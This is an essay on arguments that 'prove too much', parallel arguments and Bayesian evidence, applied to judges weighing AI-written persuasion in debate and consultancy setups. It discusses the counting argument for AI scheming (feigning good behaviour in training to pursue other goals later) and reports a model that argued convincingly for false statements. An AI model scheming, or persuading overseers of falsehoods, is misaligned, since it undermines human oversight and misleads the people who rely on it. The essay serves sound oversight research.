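# Detecting Arguments That Prove Too Much in AI-Generated Persuasion

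## What it means for an argument to prove too much

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning would also establish something known to be false. Scott Alexander's blog essay *Proving Too Much* (2013) introduces the idea with an example in which a believer tells an atheist that atheism is a mistake because nobody can disprove the existence of God. Nobody can disprove the existence of Bigfoot either, so by the same reasoning it would be a mistake to disbelieve in Bigfoot. This is a reason to reject the believer's argument, but it leaves open whether God exists.

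An *argument template* is what remains of an argument when its subject matter is removed. The believer's template is "nobody can disprove X, so nobody should disbelieve in X." A *substitution test* replaces X with other things. The Bigfoot version is a *parallel argument* because it has the same template and a conclusion that neither side wants to accept.

This old fault now also appears in arguments written by language models. A model will usually write a competent case for whichever side of a question its user picks, and some proposals for supervising advanced AI depend on a person or a weaker model evaluating arguments that AIs have written. It would help that judge to know which arguments would have seemed just as good in support of the wrong answer.

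### Three faults that people run together

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning, applied to another case, gives an answer the listener already knows is wrong. Suppose a parent refuses to buy a child a phone because the phone company only wants to make money. The company that makes the child's shoes also only wants to make money, so the same reasoning would rule out buying shoes, and the parent does not want the child to go barefoot. One such case is enough, even if the reasoning gives the right answer in others. This failure does not show that the parent should buy the phone, since the company's desire for money is no reason to buy it.

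Compare an argument about school hours. Nobody has shown that starting an hour later would do any harm, so the school should start later. But if nobody has studied the present timetable either, then nobody has shown that it does any harm, and the school should keep it. This is a *reversible argument*, one whose template supports a claim and its denial equally well. A listener can throw it out without knowing anything about sleep or bus schedules, because the two conclusions exclude each other and the reasoning favours neither. That is a real convenience. To fault the parent's argument a listener has to find some other case with a known answer, whereas here it is enough to turn the argument round. (The reversal does depend on the premise holding on both sides. If somebody had measured the harm done by early starts, only one of the two arguments would survive.)

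Some objections can be made to any claim. *Fully general counterargument*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, defines the term as an argument that someone can use to discount any conclusion they dislike, and gives the example "you're just saying that because you're exhibiting X bias". Readers of *List of Fully General Counterarguments*, a post on the same forum, added others, such as saying "I used to believe that too when I was your age", or asking "but how do you know that?" after every answer until the other person runs out of answers, as everyone eventually does. Either would work as well against the claim that the Earth orbits the Sun as against a claim about ghosts.

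One of those readers remarked that a fully general objection always proves too much. That seems right, because some of the claims it would rule out are true. It also counts against both a claim and its denial. But an argument can prove too much without being a fully general objection. The parent's argument about the phone fails when applied to shoes, yet it is far from an objection to every claim.

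An objection that anyone could raise against anything may still be correct, since people are sometimes biased. Another reader of the list pointed out that an opponent may really be a clever arguer who has filtered the evidence, and that this could be a good reason to look for other evidence after the conversation. But because "you are biased" can be said to anyone, something has to tie the charge to the case at hand. If the charge is that an adviser earns a commission on the fund he recommends and none on the other, for example, a client can check it. The complaint "that's just a fully general counterargument" can also be made to anybody. It is fair when it is accurate, as one reader insisted, and the accused can explain why if it is not.

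### Where the terms come from

The technique is much older than its name. In the eleventh century, the monk Gaunilo answered Anselm's proof of God's existence with a parallel proof that a perfect island exists. By 1828 the phrase was common enough that Richard Whately's *Elements of Rhetoric* gives it as the usual name for showing that an argument establishes "besides the conclusion drawn, another, which is manifestly inadmissible". Whately's example is a Dr. Campbell's claim that every correct syllogism is worthless because it begs the question. Whately replies that if this objection succeeds at all, it succeeds against all reasoning. Campbell's objection is a fully general counterargument by the definitions above, so the phrase covered both the broad fault and this narrower one from early on.

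Whately also thought that it is hard to explain to someone untrained in logic why an argument is inconclusive, but that the same person can see that it matches another argument with an absurd conclusion. He had tried this in an anonymous pamphlet, which took the kind of objection that sceptics raised against the Bible and applied it to the accepted history of Napoleon. He admitted that some readers missed the irony, which is a counterexample to his claim. The claim is a teacher's observation, and experiments are needed to test whether ordinary readers do see the match.

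Two decades later the American professor Henry Coppée devoted a section to the fault in his own *Elements of Rhetoric* (1850). In his example, a master beats a slave to death, and someone concludes that a system which allows this is evil. But a husband has beaten his wife to death, and a father his child, so the same reasoning would condemn marriage and fatherhood too. Slavery was evil, so the example also shows that an argument can prove too much and still have a true conclusion. Coppée's own moral was that such bad arguments injure the cause they are meant to serve. A better argument against slavery would name something that marriage lacks, such as the slave's inability to leave, which a reader of Alexander's essay suggested.

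Philosophers then wrote little about the subject. In *On Proving Too Much*, Moti Mizrahi found that most writing on the charge dated from the nineteenth century, including an 1879 textbook that repeats the maxim "he that proves too much, proves nothing".

Alexander's essay brought the phrase to an online readership. He likes the tactic because it is fast. A dishonest speaker, he writes, only needs an argument that the opponent cannot disprove in the time available, which might be three minutes in a presidential debate. Untangling a bad argument step by step can take far longer than that, while giving a parallel argument takes seconds. The essay's first sentence called the challenge a fallacy, and a reader asked how a fallacy could also be a valid technique. Alexander agreed that the naming was confusing. He clarified that the fallacy is having an argument that proves too much, and the technique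 is pointing that out. The technique shows that an argument has a flaw somewhere, but not where it is.

The term "fully general counterargument" comes from a different source, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an essayist on human reasoning and AI. His *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007) describes an acquaintance to whom he had explained that clever people are good at arguing away evidence they dislike. The next time Yudkowsky said something unwelcome, the man accused him of being a sophisticated arguer, without pointing to any particular flaw in what he had said. The man "had acquired yet another Fully General Counterargument" from a true piece of psychology. Yudkowsky also describes telling his mother that experts who claim 99% confidence are right only about 70% of the time, and she said she was going to use this all the time.

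A commenter on LessWrong's repost of *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* argued that knowledge of biases is easy to use against opponents because some bias will seem superficially relevant to whatever they say, and the accusation will damage them in front of an audience even if it is untrue. The commenter contrasted this with knowledge of mathematics, since it is hard to see how anyone would use that the same way.

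### Arguments written to order

Human advocates have always been able to argue a side they do not believe, and language models make this easy on any subject. For *Measuring model persuasiveness*, an early study, Anthropic prompted its models to write arguments of about 250 words for claims the researchers had chosen. Training a model to be honest does not remove this ability, and isn't necessarily meant to. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* explains that Anthropic's term "performative assertions" covers what one says while playing devil's advocate or another character.

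A recent experiment shows how complete the symmetry can be. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, one true and one false in each pair, and had a single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, defend both. In one pair, the true statement is that United States policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft. The false one is that the policy concerned exploratory research, which sounds right to anyone who believes that such aircraft never existed. The researchers worried that models trained to be truthful would drift towards agreement while using different words, so they required each side's reasoning to fit its assigned position. Under this rule, the model argued for every false statement in the set.

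The fact that a case for the exploratory-research story is well written therefore tells a reader very little, because the case for the other story would have been well written too. The arguments themselves are not necessarily reversible, though. A model that can argue both sides will often argue them differently, citing one set of events for the true statement and inventing or misdescribing another for the false one. The substitution test catches templates that would work for any conclusion, but it doesn't catch a specific argument built on an invented fact. An advocate with little real evidence may rely more on material that would suit any conclusion, but this is only a plausible guess.

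Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, start from the same difficulty that models now give people arguments they could not have produced themselves, and people cannot tell whether to accept a claim just by reading the argument for it. They count only checks that have a known chance of failing when the claim is false, however the model answers. Suppose a model has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it contains no clashes. If the schedule has to meet 50 requirements and the organiser tests one at random, a schedule with a clash will fail at least one time in 50. Passing one test is weak evidence, but the organiser can repeat the test. A well-written paragraph about how carefully the model balanced the speakers' needs does not provide such a check, because the model could write it for a schedule full of clashes.

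### Judge, debate and consultancy

Research on supervising AI through argument has settled on a few standard arrangements. All of them have a *judge*, the person or model that decides which answer or argument to accept. The judge typically knows less about the question than the AI does, since a judge who could work out the answer alone would not need the arguments.

In a *debate*, two AIs argue against each other by taking turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. They state that the proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which they regard as an empirical question.

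"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, advising someone on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. By then the judge has heard a single line of argument rather than everything that could be said about the two destinations.

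In *consultancy*, a single adviser argues for one of two answers without an opponent, and the judge may question it. Experimenters usually assign it the wrong answer half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a baseline for debate and as a deliberately pessimistic model of training on human ratings. They warn that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, such training will teach a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Zhang and colleagues observe that everyday chatbot use closely resembles consultancy, since one person questions one model about its answer. The main difference is that nobody assigns the chatbot a wrong answer to defend half the time.

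If the traveller had consulted only Bob, the passport might never have come up. But an opponent helps only if the judge can tell a good objection from an empty one. Alice could have said instead that holidays always look better in the brochure. That is more or less true, but it counts against Alaska as much as Bali. A judge who mistakes it for an objection to Bali alone may send the traveller to Alaska for no reason.

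## How a parallel argument refutes, and when it fails

Anselm argued for God's existence from two premises. God is by definition the greatest conceivable being. If God did not exist, God would not be the greatest conceivable being, because existing is greater than not existing. Therefore God exists. Gaunilo replaced God with a perfect island. The perfect island is by definition the greatest conceivable island, and it would not be the greatest if it did not exist, so it exists. There is no such island, so the argument for it is flawed, and Gaunilo inferred that Anselm's argument is flawed too.

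### Three complaints under one name

Mizrahi noticed that people who say an argument proves too much can mean quite different things, and urged them to decide which they mean. They may mean that one of its premises is false. Applied to Anselm, that complaint runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Anselm's argument is valid, so that its conclusion must be true if its premises are.
2. Gaunilo's argument has the same logical form, so it is valid too.
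3. Gaunilo's conclusion is false.
4. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise, so Gaunilo's has one.
5. Therefore Anselm's has one as well.

A critic who finds the premises acceptable can reject the argument's form instead. Suppose Anselm's premises are true. Then Gaunilo's are true as well. But Gaunilo's conclusion is false, so his argument is invalid, and so is Anselm's, because it has the same form.

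Each of these derivations relies on more than logical form. If two arguments have the same form, either both are valid or neither is, but one can have true premises while the other has a false one. "All dogs are mammals, Rex is a dog, so Rex is a mammal" has the same form as "All dogs are fish, Rex is a dog, so Rex is a fish", but the false premise about fish is no reason to doubt the argument about mammals. So Gaunilo also has to persuade people that Anselm's premises are no better than his own. A defender of Anselm can reply that no island could be the greatest conceivable one, since another beach would always improve it, whereas a being that knows everything and can do anything could not be improved. Whether or not this reply succeeds, it is the right kind of reply, because it cites a difference that bears on whether a premise is true.

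The mildest complaint is that the support is inconclusive. Someone might infer that a restaurant is good because it is full, but the motorway service station is full too, and the food there is bad. A full dining room may still be some reason to expect a good meal. Most everyday arguments only claim to give reasons of this kind, so this is often the only complaint a critic can justify.

### Knowing that there is a flaw without knowing where

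Gaunilo's island argument does not show which of Anselm's steps to reject. *Refutation by Parallel Argument* (Juthe, 2008) discusses a pair of arguments whose flaw is even harder to find. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick set out, but did not endorse, an argument for a moral government of the universe. Its first premise is that what I have most reason to do is always what will make me happiest in the long run. The second is that what I have most reason to do is also always what morality requires. The third is that, without a moral government of the universe, what will make me happiest in the long run would sometimes differ from what morality requires. The argument concludes that there is such a government.

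J. L. Mackie answered with the example of a general who reasons that if the enemy is advancing in overwhelming strength, his army must withdraw or be wiped out. He must not let it be wiped out, and he must not withdraw, because that would let down his allies. He concludes that the enemy is not advancing in overwhelming strength.

The general's reasoning is clearly bad. Juthe thinks the parallel exposes a hidden false premise in Sidgwick's argument, that facts about what it is rational to do can settle what the world is like, and that the parallel would refute the argument even if nobody could state this premise. That is slightly too strong. If Sidgwick's stated premises are true and his conclusion follows from them, then the conclusion is true regardless of the parallel. The parallel shows instead that Sidgwick isn't entitled to assert both of the opening premises before finding out whether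 the universe has a moral government, just as the general cannot fix his duties before finding out where the enemy is.

A parallel argument can expose a flaw even when nobody knows which conclusion is false. Juthe takes an example from Michael Huemer's reply to an argument of Hume's. When we back away from a table, the thing we are directly aware of seems to shrink, but the real table does not. If things we are directly aware of are always as they appear, then we are aware only of a mental image. Huemer observed that the thing we are directly aware of also seems to be the real table, so by the same principle it is the real table. The two conclusions contradict each other, so a reader can distrust the principle without a theory of perception.

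### What two arguments have to share

Philosophers disagree about what parallel arguments have in common. In *Logical Analogies*, Govier (1985) called it the core of the argument. One of her examples is the child-care writer Penelope Leach's reply to people who said that group care must be acceptable for toddlers because toddlers adapt to it. Leach pointed out that a thirteen-year-old who has to run the household after her mother dies will also adapt, but nobody concludes that this is good for her. Both arguments move from "children can adapt to this" to "this is acceptable". Logic textbooks don't treat "can adapt" as a logical term, so a formal translation would miss what the arguments share. Govier compares recognising this shared core to seeing that a red circle and a blue circle have the same shape.

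She also shows that matching wording isn't enough to give two arguments the same form. "Joe is famous, anyone famous is rich, so Joe is rich" is valid. "Sherlock Holmes is fictional, anyone fictional is real, so Sherlock Holmes is real" matches it phrase by phrase, yet most philosophers would hesitate to say it has the same form, because "real" doesn't describe a person the way "rich" does. People have to judge what matters in an argument before they can write down its form.

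In *By Parity of Reasoning*, Woods and Hudak (1989) hold that to argue from analogy is to argue that two arguments succeed or fail together because they share a deep structure. Anyone who accepts one and rejects the other is then being inconsistent, which is a more serious charge than overlooking a resemblance. Their main example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion after rape, in which you wake to find that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected your kidneys to a dying violinist. Woods and Hudak restate the story in general terms: one person has come to depend on another for life, without the second person's consent and for an indefinite time, and the second person suffers grievous losses of movement, privacy and income. They judge that most pregnancies do not fit this description, so the analogy as they have reconstructed it fails.

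Guarini (2001), in *On the Limits of the Woods-Hudak Reconstruction of Analogical Argument*, doubts that anyone can always write such a description in full. He imagines a violinist whose brother Jack promised to help, signed a contract, took a large fee, and then disconnected himself. Jack's case can fit the general description, but it is much less clear that he may leave. One could add that the connected person must have done nothing to create an obligation. But another duty might override that obligation, and something else might override that duty, so the list of conditions may never end. Guarini's best evidence comes from law. According to an American legal text on trade secrets, no exact definition of a trade secret is possible, yet lawyers still argue productively about whether one case resembles another.

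Juthe requires a one-to-one correspondence between the parts of each argument that are supposed to support its conclusion, but doesn't require the arguments to share a form. For example, someone might argue that there are probably no moral principles, because even rational people disagree about what they are. A parallel argument would be that mountains probably have no heights, because people disagree about exactly what those heights are. But mountains do have heights. The disagreement in one argument corresponds to the disagreement in the other, and each is used to support the same kind of conclusion. Juthe cites Sidgwick and the general as evidence that shared form is unnecessary, since Sidgwick's argument looks valid as stated and the general's plainly isn't.

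These accounts matter most when somebody denies that two arguments are parallel. If Govier is right, the parties may see the core differently and have little more to say to each other. Woods and Hudak would ask the objector for a line of the shared structure that one case doesn't satisfy, and Juthe would ask for a part that has no counterpart. All three count a difference only if it matters to the conclusion. A defender of Juthe's sceptic could say that people can measure a mountain but not a moral principle. That difference is relevant because measuring the mountain gives people a reason to believe in its height even when they disagree about it.

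### The substitution test as a procedure

These accounts support a procedure that does not depend on settling the dispute about form. Govier reports an exchange that illustrates it. Norman Podhoretz had argued that marijuana leads to heroin in about as many cases as there are heroin addicts, since nearly all addicts had begun by smoking marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger replied that nearly all had begun by drinking water.

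1. **Extract the template.** It has to keep everything the argument relies on. Here it is "very few heroin addicts did not start with X, so X leads people to heroin".
2. **Substitute a claim whose truth or falsity is already known.** Heidelberger chose water, which does not lead people to heroin.
3. **Check that the premises are still as plausible as they were.** The premise about water is at least as true as the one about marijuana. Had it been false, the test would have ended here, because a false premise would be enough to explain the false conclusion.
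4. **Look for a relevant difference.** Almost everyone drinks water, including people who never touch heroin. A defender of Podhoretz could say that addicts smoked marijuana far more often than other people did.
5. **Decide.** The argument as stated fails, because it never compared addicts with anyone else. If the defender adds the comparison, the argument changes and water is no longer a parallel.

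The critic can then start again with the new template, "addicts did X more often than other people, so X leads to heroin". People who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often than people who don't, but the lighters don't cause it. The defender now has to rule out a common cause. In each round the defender has to give a more specific argument, which is useful even when neither side wins.

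Substituting some claims known to be true is also useful, because a template that gives the right answer nearly every time may still be a decent rule of thumb, as in the full restaurant example. An argument that passes the test may still fail on a substitution nobody tried.

A judge who knows nothing about drugs can complete the first three steps with some knowledge of water. Looking for a relevant difference is harder because the judge has to know which differences affect addiction. So the test saves a non-expert some work, but it helps least with the main point of disagreement.

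### Four objections to the method

Davies (2012), in *Can we have a Theory of Fallacies?*, argues that no argument has a single form. Every argument has the form "something, therefore something", including the bad argument "Paris is in France, therefore Moscow is in Spain". If sharing a form with a bad argument were enough to refute an argument, this example would refute them all. A critic can require the parallel to match more of the structure, but Davies doubts that anyone can say how much is enough. For example, "the wall is red, therefore it is not green" looks like "the wall is red, therefore it is not crumbling", but only the first conclusion follows.

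Davies largely answers that last example himself. The inference about green relies on the unstated premise that nothing is both red and green, which is true with suitable qualifications. The inference about crumbling would need the premise that nothing is both red and crumbling, which is false. The third step of the test therefore catches the bad parallel if someone states these premises. Juthe suggests a way to force this. In reply to the claim that people with nothing to hide should not mind internet surveillance, a Swedish newspaper asked why they lock the lavatory door. A defender of surveillance can reply that lavatories are not the internet. The newspaper's objection is harder to dismiss if it presents the lavatory as a counterexample to the general rule that people with nothing to hide should not mind being watched, because the defender then has to produce a better rule.

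Davies's second objection is more ingenious. Refuting by analogy seems to require the inference "some argument of this form is invalid, therefore every argument of this form is invalid". That inference has the same form as "some Englishman is a drunkard, therefore every Englishman is a drunkard", which is a terrible argument, so the method is invalid by its own standard.

Davies is right that one failure of a form doesn't make every argument with that form worthless, but a careful critic doesn't need to claim that it does. A valid form never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so a single failure shows that the form gives no guarantee. Davies borrows two examples from Aristotle that share a form. In one, honey is yellow and this is yellow, so this is honey. In the other, rain makes the ground wet and the ground is wet, so it has rained. The second is a sensible guess, because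 not much else wets the courtyard and the street overnight. The critic can properly challenge the arguer to say what supports the argument besides its form. Davies thinks there is nothing wrong with saying "you might as well argue" something else, as long as nobody mistakes this for a proof.

*Arguments that arguments prove too much often prove too much*, an online essay, says that the charge of proving too much can be made against nearly anything. Its example is an argument that saving infinitely many shrimp from torture is better than saving one person, since there is some chance that shrimp can suffer and any chance multiplied by infinity is infinite. A commenter replied that the same would hold for electrons. The essay objects that the argument's structure may be sound. It is better to save infinitely many humans from torture than to save one person, and the argument for that has the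 same structure, so if the electron case refutes the structure, it refutes this argument too. The essay recommends attacking a premise directly, and notes that the electron version has its own weakness, since nobody has any reason to think that a given event would hurt an electron rather than please it.

This is a good objection to careless parallels. It doesn't touch the version of the charge that aims at a premise, however. The arguments about shrimp and electrons both assume that the tiniest chance of suffering counts in full once one multiplies it by infinity, and the electrons are a vivid way of asking whether anyone believes that. The humans don't need the assumption, because nobody doubts that they suffer. (The standard defence is as easy to abuse as the charge. Juthe points out that someone can answer any comparison at all with "that's not the same thing", because two different things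 always differ somehow. Whether audiences are moved by parallel arguments anyway is a question for experiments.)

Finally, the supposedly absurd conclusion may be true. Harry Gensler argued against abortion on the ground that you would not consent to having been aborted. Bryan Wilson replied that you would not consent to your parents having prevented your conception either, so the reasoning would also make contraception normally wrong. Most people reject that conclusion, but someone who already thinks contraception is wrong can take Wilson's parallel as a second argument for their view. According to Juthe, a parallel is stronger the more clearly the two arguments match, the parallel's premises are true, and its conclusion is false. In a discussion with one person, it is enough that this person rejects the conclusion. Someone who would legalise marijuana because it is no more dangerous than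 alcohol can be asked whether driving without a seat belt should be legal because it is no more dangerous than hang gliding. This parallel fails if they oppose seat belt laws, because they will accept its conclusion.

### A contested case: would the argument for scheming also show that neural networks cannot learn?

In AI safety, "scheming" means behaving well during training in order to pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on scheming, set out a *counting argument* for expecting it. A non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them. So there are many more possible schemers than non-schemers, and other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

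Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parallel argument about overfitting, in which a neural network memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. A network that generalises has to do something fairly specific with new examples, while one that overfits can do almost anything with them, so many more possible networks overfit. By this argument, training will probably produce a network that overfits, but in fact trained networks usually generalise.

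Belrose and Pope quantified this for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs to add and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every pair has about 430 million digits. The network trained on 992 problems. Belrose and Pope tried to compute what share of the assignments that get those 992 right also get more than half of the other problems right, but the share was too small for the software they used, and the network still learned to add. Training can also produce networks that do badly on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded failure on a separate set of examples and got networks that were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data.

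Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule of giving every possibility the same probability when nothing favours any of them. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

Several people replied that the cases differ. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, objected that the parody counts possible patterns of answers when it should count networks. Many different networks can produce the same pattern, and simpler patterns can be produced by more networks. Suppose that a network has 1,000 bits of storage. If a rule for addition takes up 100 of them, the other 900 can be anything, so 2^900 networks add. If memorising the examples takes 600 bits, only 2^400 networks do that. Counted this way, far more networks generalise than memorise, so counting correctly predicts that trained networks generalise.

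That saves counting arguments in general, but the one for scheming needs further support. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay tried to supply it by arguing that a network that overfits has to store its answers, whereas a capable schemer works them out as it goes, because giving good answers serves whatever goal it has. The schemer could therefore have any goal and still perform well in training. If this is right, the difference is relevant and the parallel fails.

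Another reader asked what counting the possibilities adds once they are weighted by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but "about 0.6" is a very safe guess. The same reader mentioned an agent that learned to run to the right in a video game because the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right edge. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, even though a vast number of stranger rules would also have fitted the training. But that agent was not capable of scheming, so it is weak evidence about systems that are.

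In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Carlsmith defended a looser version of the argument, which says only that scheming deserves substantial weight because so many goals could lead to it. Suppose Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, so "Chinese" is a sensible guess. We then learn that he also chose among a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and that he played golf. The same kind of reasoning would have predicted a film, but that hardly makes "Chinese" a bad guess about dinner. Carlsmith asks what feature training prefers, and why schemers lack it, if the success of neural networks shows instead that training actively avoids schemers.

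How much the parallel achieves therefore depends on how strong the original argument was supposed to be. Giving equal weight to every pattern of answers made it all but certain that the network would fail at addition. The network succeeded, which refutes that kind of counting. A looser argument claims only that something deserves substantial weight. Being wrong once doesn't refute that claim, as Bob's dinner shows, but being wrong every time should, and networks have now generalised in a great many tasks. But those are successes at producing the right outputs, which a schemer would produce too. They weaken the looser argument, but refuting it would take evidence about how training shapes goals. Matthew Barnett took a similar position in the same discussion. He agreed that both versions were weak but denied that the looser one was "no evidence". He thought a better argument for scheming was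 that flawed training might reward it directly, which a parallel about counting doesn't address.

The dispute was still going in May 2026, when *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* added an old puzzle about circles. If a chord is drawn at random across a circle, how likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle? The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord at right angles to it, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The question has no answer until somebody specifies how the chord is chosen, and the post argues that the same is true of questions about the goals of a "random" AI.

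A commenter objected that nearly every reasonable way of choosing would still give friendly goals only a tiny share of the possibilities. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and replied with another parallel. Of all the possible DNA that would build something at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would build something with legs, since most of the results would be blobs of brain, yet evolution gave mice legs. Another commenter objected that the post was a fully general argument against using probabilities in any new situation. The author denied this, and said that counting is a poor way to choose starting probabilities and makes people overconfident. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author gives counting some weight as evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers actually train these systems.

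## Why an argument available for every claim is no evidence

A parallel argument can show that another argument is flawed, but it leaves open how far a listener should change their mind after hearing one that is merely weak. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer. It is simplest when written in odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false:

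odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. Suppose a dealer describes every used car on the lot as "a great little runner". A buyer will hear this whether the car is sound or not, so the ratio is 1 and the odds that the car is sound stay the same, though the description may well be true. If the dealer used it for 90% of the sound cars and only 30% of the others, the ratio would be 3, and a buyer who began with even odds should then think it 75% likely that the car is sound.

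### A critic that nearly always objects

An AI critic that objects to 98% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones would seem excellent to anyone who tested it only on wrong answers, even though its objections are almost no evidence that an answer is wrong.

Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 wrong answers and 1,000 right ones, and objects to 980 of the wrong answers and 950 of the right ones. Of its 1,930 objections, 980 are to wrong answers, so an objection should move a judge who began with even odds to a probability of 50.8% that the answer is wrong. The critic stays silent about 20 wrong answers and 50 right ones, so silence raises the probability that the answer is right to 50 out of 70, or 71.4%. Silence is the better evidence because it is two and a half times as common when the answer is right, but it occurs in only 70 of the 2,000 cases.

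A judge starting at even odds would need 71 objections of this kind, from critics whose mistakes were independent, to become 90% confident that the answer is wrong. Asking one critic 71 times would provide weaker evidence, because it would tend to repeat its mistakes.

### Evidence has to be able to go both ways

Before the critic responds, the judge can work out that an objection has a 96.5% chance and would raise the probability that the answer is wrong by about 0.8 percentage points. Silence has a 3.5% chance and would lower that probability by 21.4 points. Weighted by their chances, the rise and the fall are both 0.75 points, so they cancel.

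The expected increases and decreases in a claim's probability always cancel, because its current probability equals the average of its probabilities after each possible observation, weighted by how likely each observation is. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* names this rule and concludes that nobody can plan an investigation that will, on average, make them more confident of what they already believe. If a result would count in favour of a claim, the absence of that result must count against the claim, at least slightly.

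Yudkowsky's example is a 1631 book by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. A wicked life counted as proof of guilt, but so did a good one, since witches supposedly liked to seem virtuous. In prison, both fear and calm counted as signs of guilt. Either inference might sound reasonable alone, and a spectator at one trial would hear only one of them, but Spee had met enough of the accused to hear both.

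Someone who reads a single argument from a language model is in the same position as the spectator. Checking the argument is easier than it was in 1631, though, because a judge can give the model the opposite facts and see whether it reaches the same conclusion.

### When the persuader's side was fixed in advance

Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer may state only truths but can leave things out. The box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds, so the stamp looks like evidence of a diamond, as does each further sign the arguer mentions. But if a buyer takes every sign at face value, an arguer with enough signs to choose from could make the buyer believe anything, so taking them at face value must be a mistake.

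The way out is to take account of how the arguer chose what to mention. Yudkowsky supposes that a coin favours either heads or tails by two to one, with even odds on which. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads? That depends on the speaker:

- If the speaker picked those three flips before looking at any of them, the answer is 89%.
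- If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the answer is 6%.
- If the speaker picks three heads at random whenever there are at least three, the answer is 59%.

An advocate with an assigned side resembles the last speaker. That speaker's report of three heads is still some evidence, because a coin that favours tails would fail to produce three heads about 30% of the time. With a hundred flips to choose from, either coin would almost certainly produce three heads, and the report would be no evidence. The existence of a good case is likewise weaker evidence when the persuader is more skilful or has more material to draw on. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested a model that argued for every statement they gave it, so the existence of a case from that model had a likelihood ratio of 1.

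The facts an argument cites can still be evidence, even when the existence of the argument is not. The blue stamp is on the box regardless of who mentions it, and a buyer who can inspect the box can count all the signs, including those the arguer left out. The critic from the earlier example also becomes more useful if the judge can check some of what it writes. Suppose that for 40% of wrong answers, it points to a specific line that the judge can confirm is mistaken. For 2% of right answers, it points to a line that the judge wrongly takes to be mistaken. Such an objection has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the probability that the answer is wrong from 50% to 95%.

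The critic's remaining objections give nothing to check. It makes them to 58% of wrong answers and 93% of right ones. Such an objection therefore raises the probability that the answer is right, to 62%, because if there were a real mistake, the critic would often have pointed to it.

People seem to reason like this about each other. A job reference that praises James only for being punctual and polite can hurt his chances. This effect is known as being damned by faint praise. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn and colleagues modelled it by adding to Bayes' rule the assumption that anything the referee left out was not there to report. The model fitted their experimental data well without any adjustable parameters.

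Yudkowsky warns that dismissing every unwelcome argument because somebody selected it would be a fully general counterargument. People who know a subject already know the best arguments for their own side. They have no reason to imagine that an opponent's awkward fact is offset by favourable ones they haven't heard, so they should count it. Someone new to the subject who has heard only one side should be much more careful. Yudkowsky thinks two opposed arguers are almost as good as one honest inquirer when there are only two boxes, since each has a motive to mention what the other leaves out, but he is less hopeful about questions with many sides.

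*Epistemic Learned Helplessness* describes what happens when a listener can't check anything. As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's alternative history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals just as obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks. One traced Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis and another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and each seemed to have proved it. They couldn't all be right, so he concluded that in ancient history a false argument sounds as convincing to him as a true one. He now ignores such arguments and accepts what the professors think.

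This follows from Bayes' rule if Alexander is right about himself, but a listener who ignores arguments keeps whatever beliefs they started with. He notes that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird. He also thinks that only people who never learn this helplessness can discover that something basic is wrong.

### Why the same form can be strong or weak

So far, the likelihood ratio has been for an argument made in a particular setting. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) uses this to explain the old puzzle of why nearly every textbook fallacy has the same form as some sensible argument.

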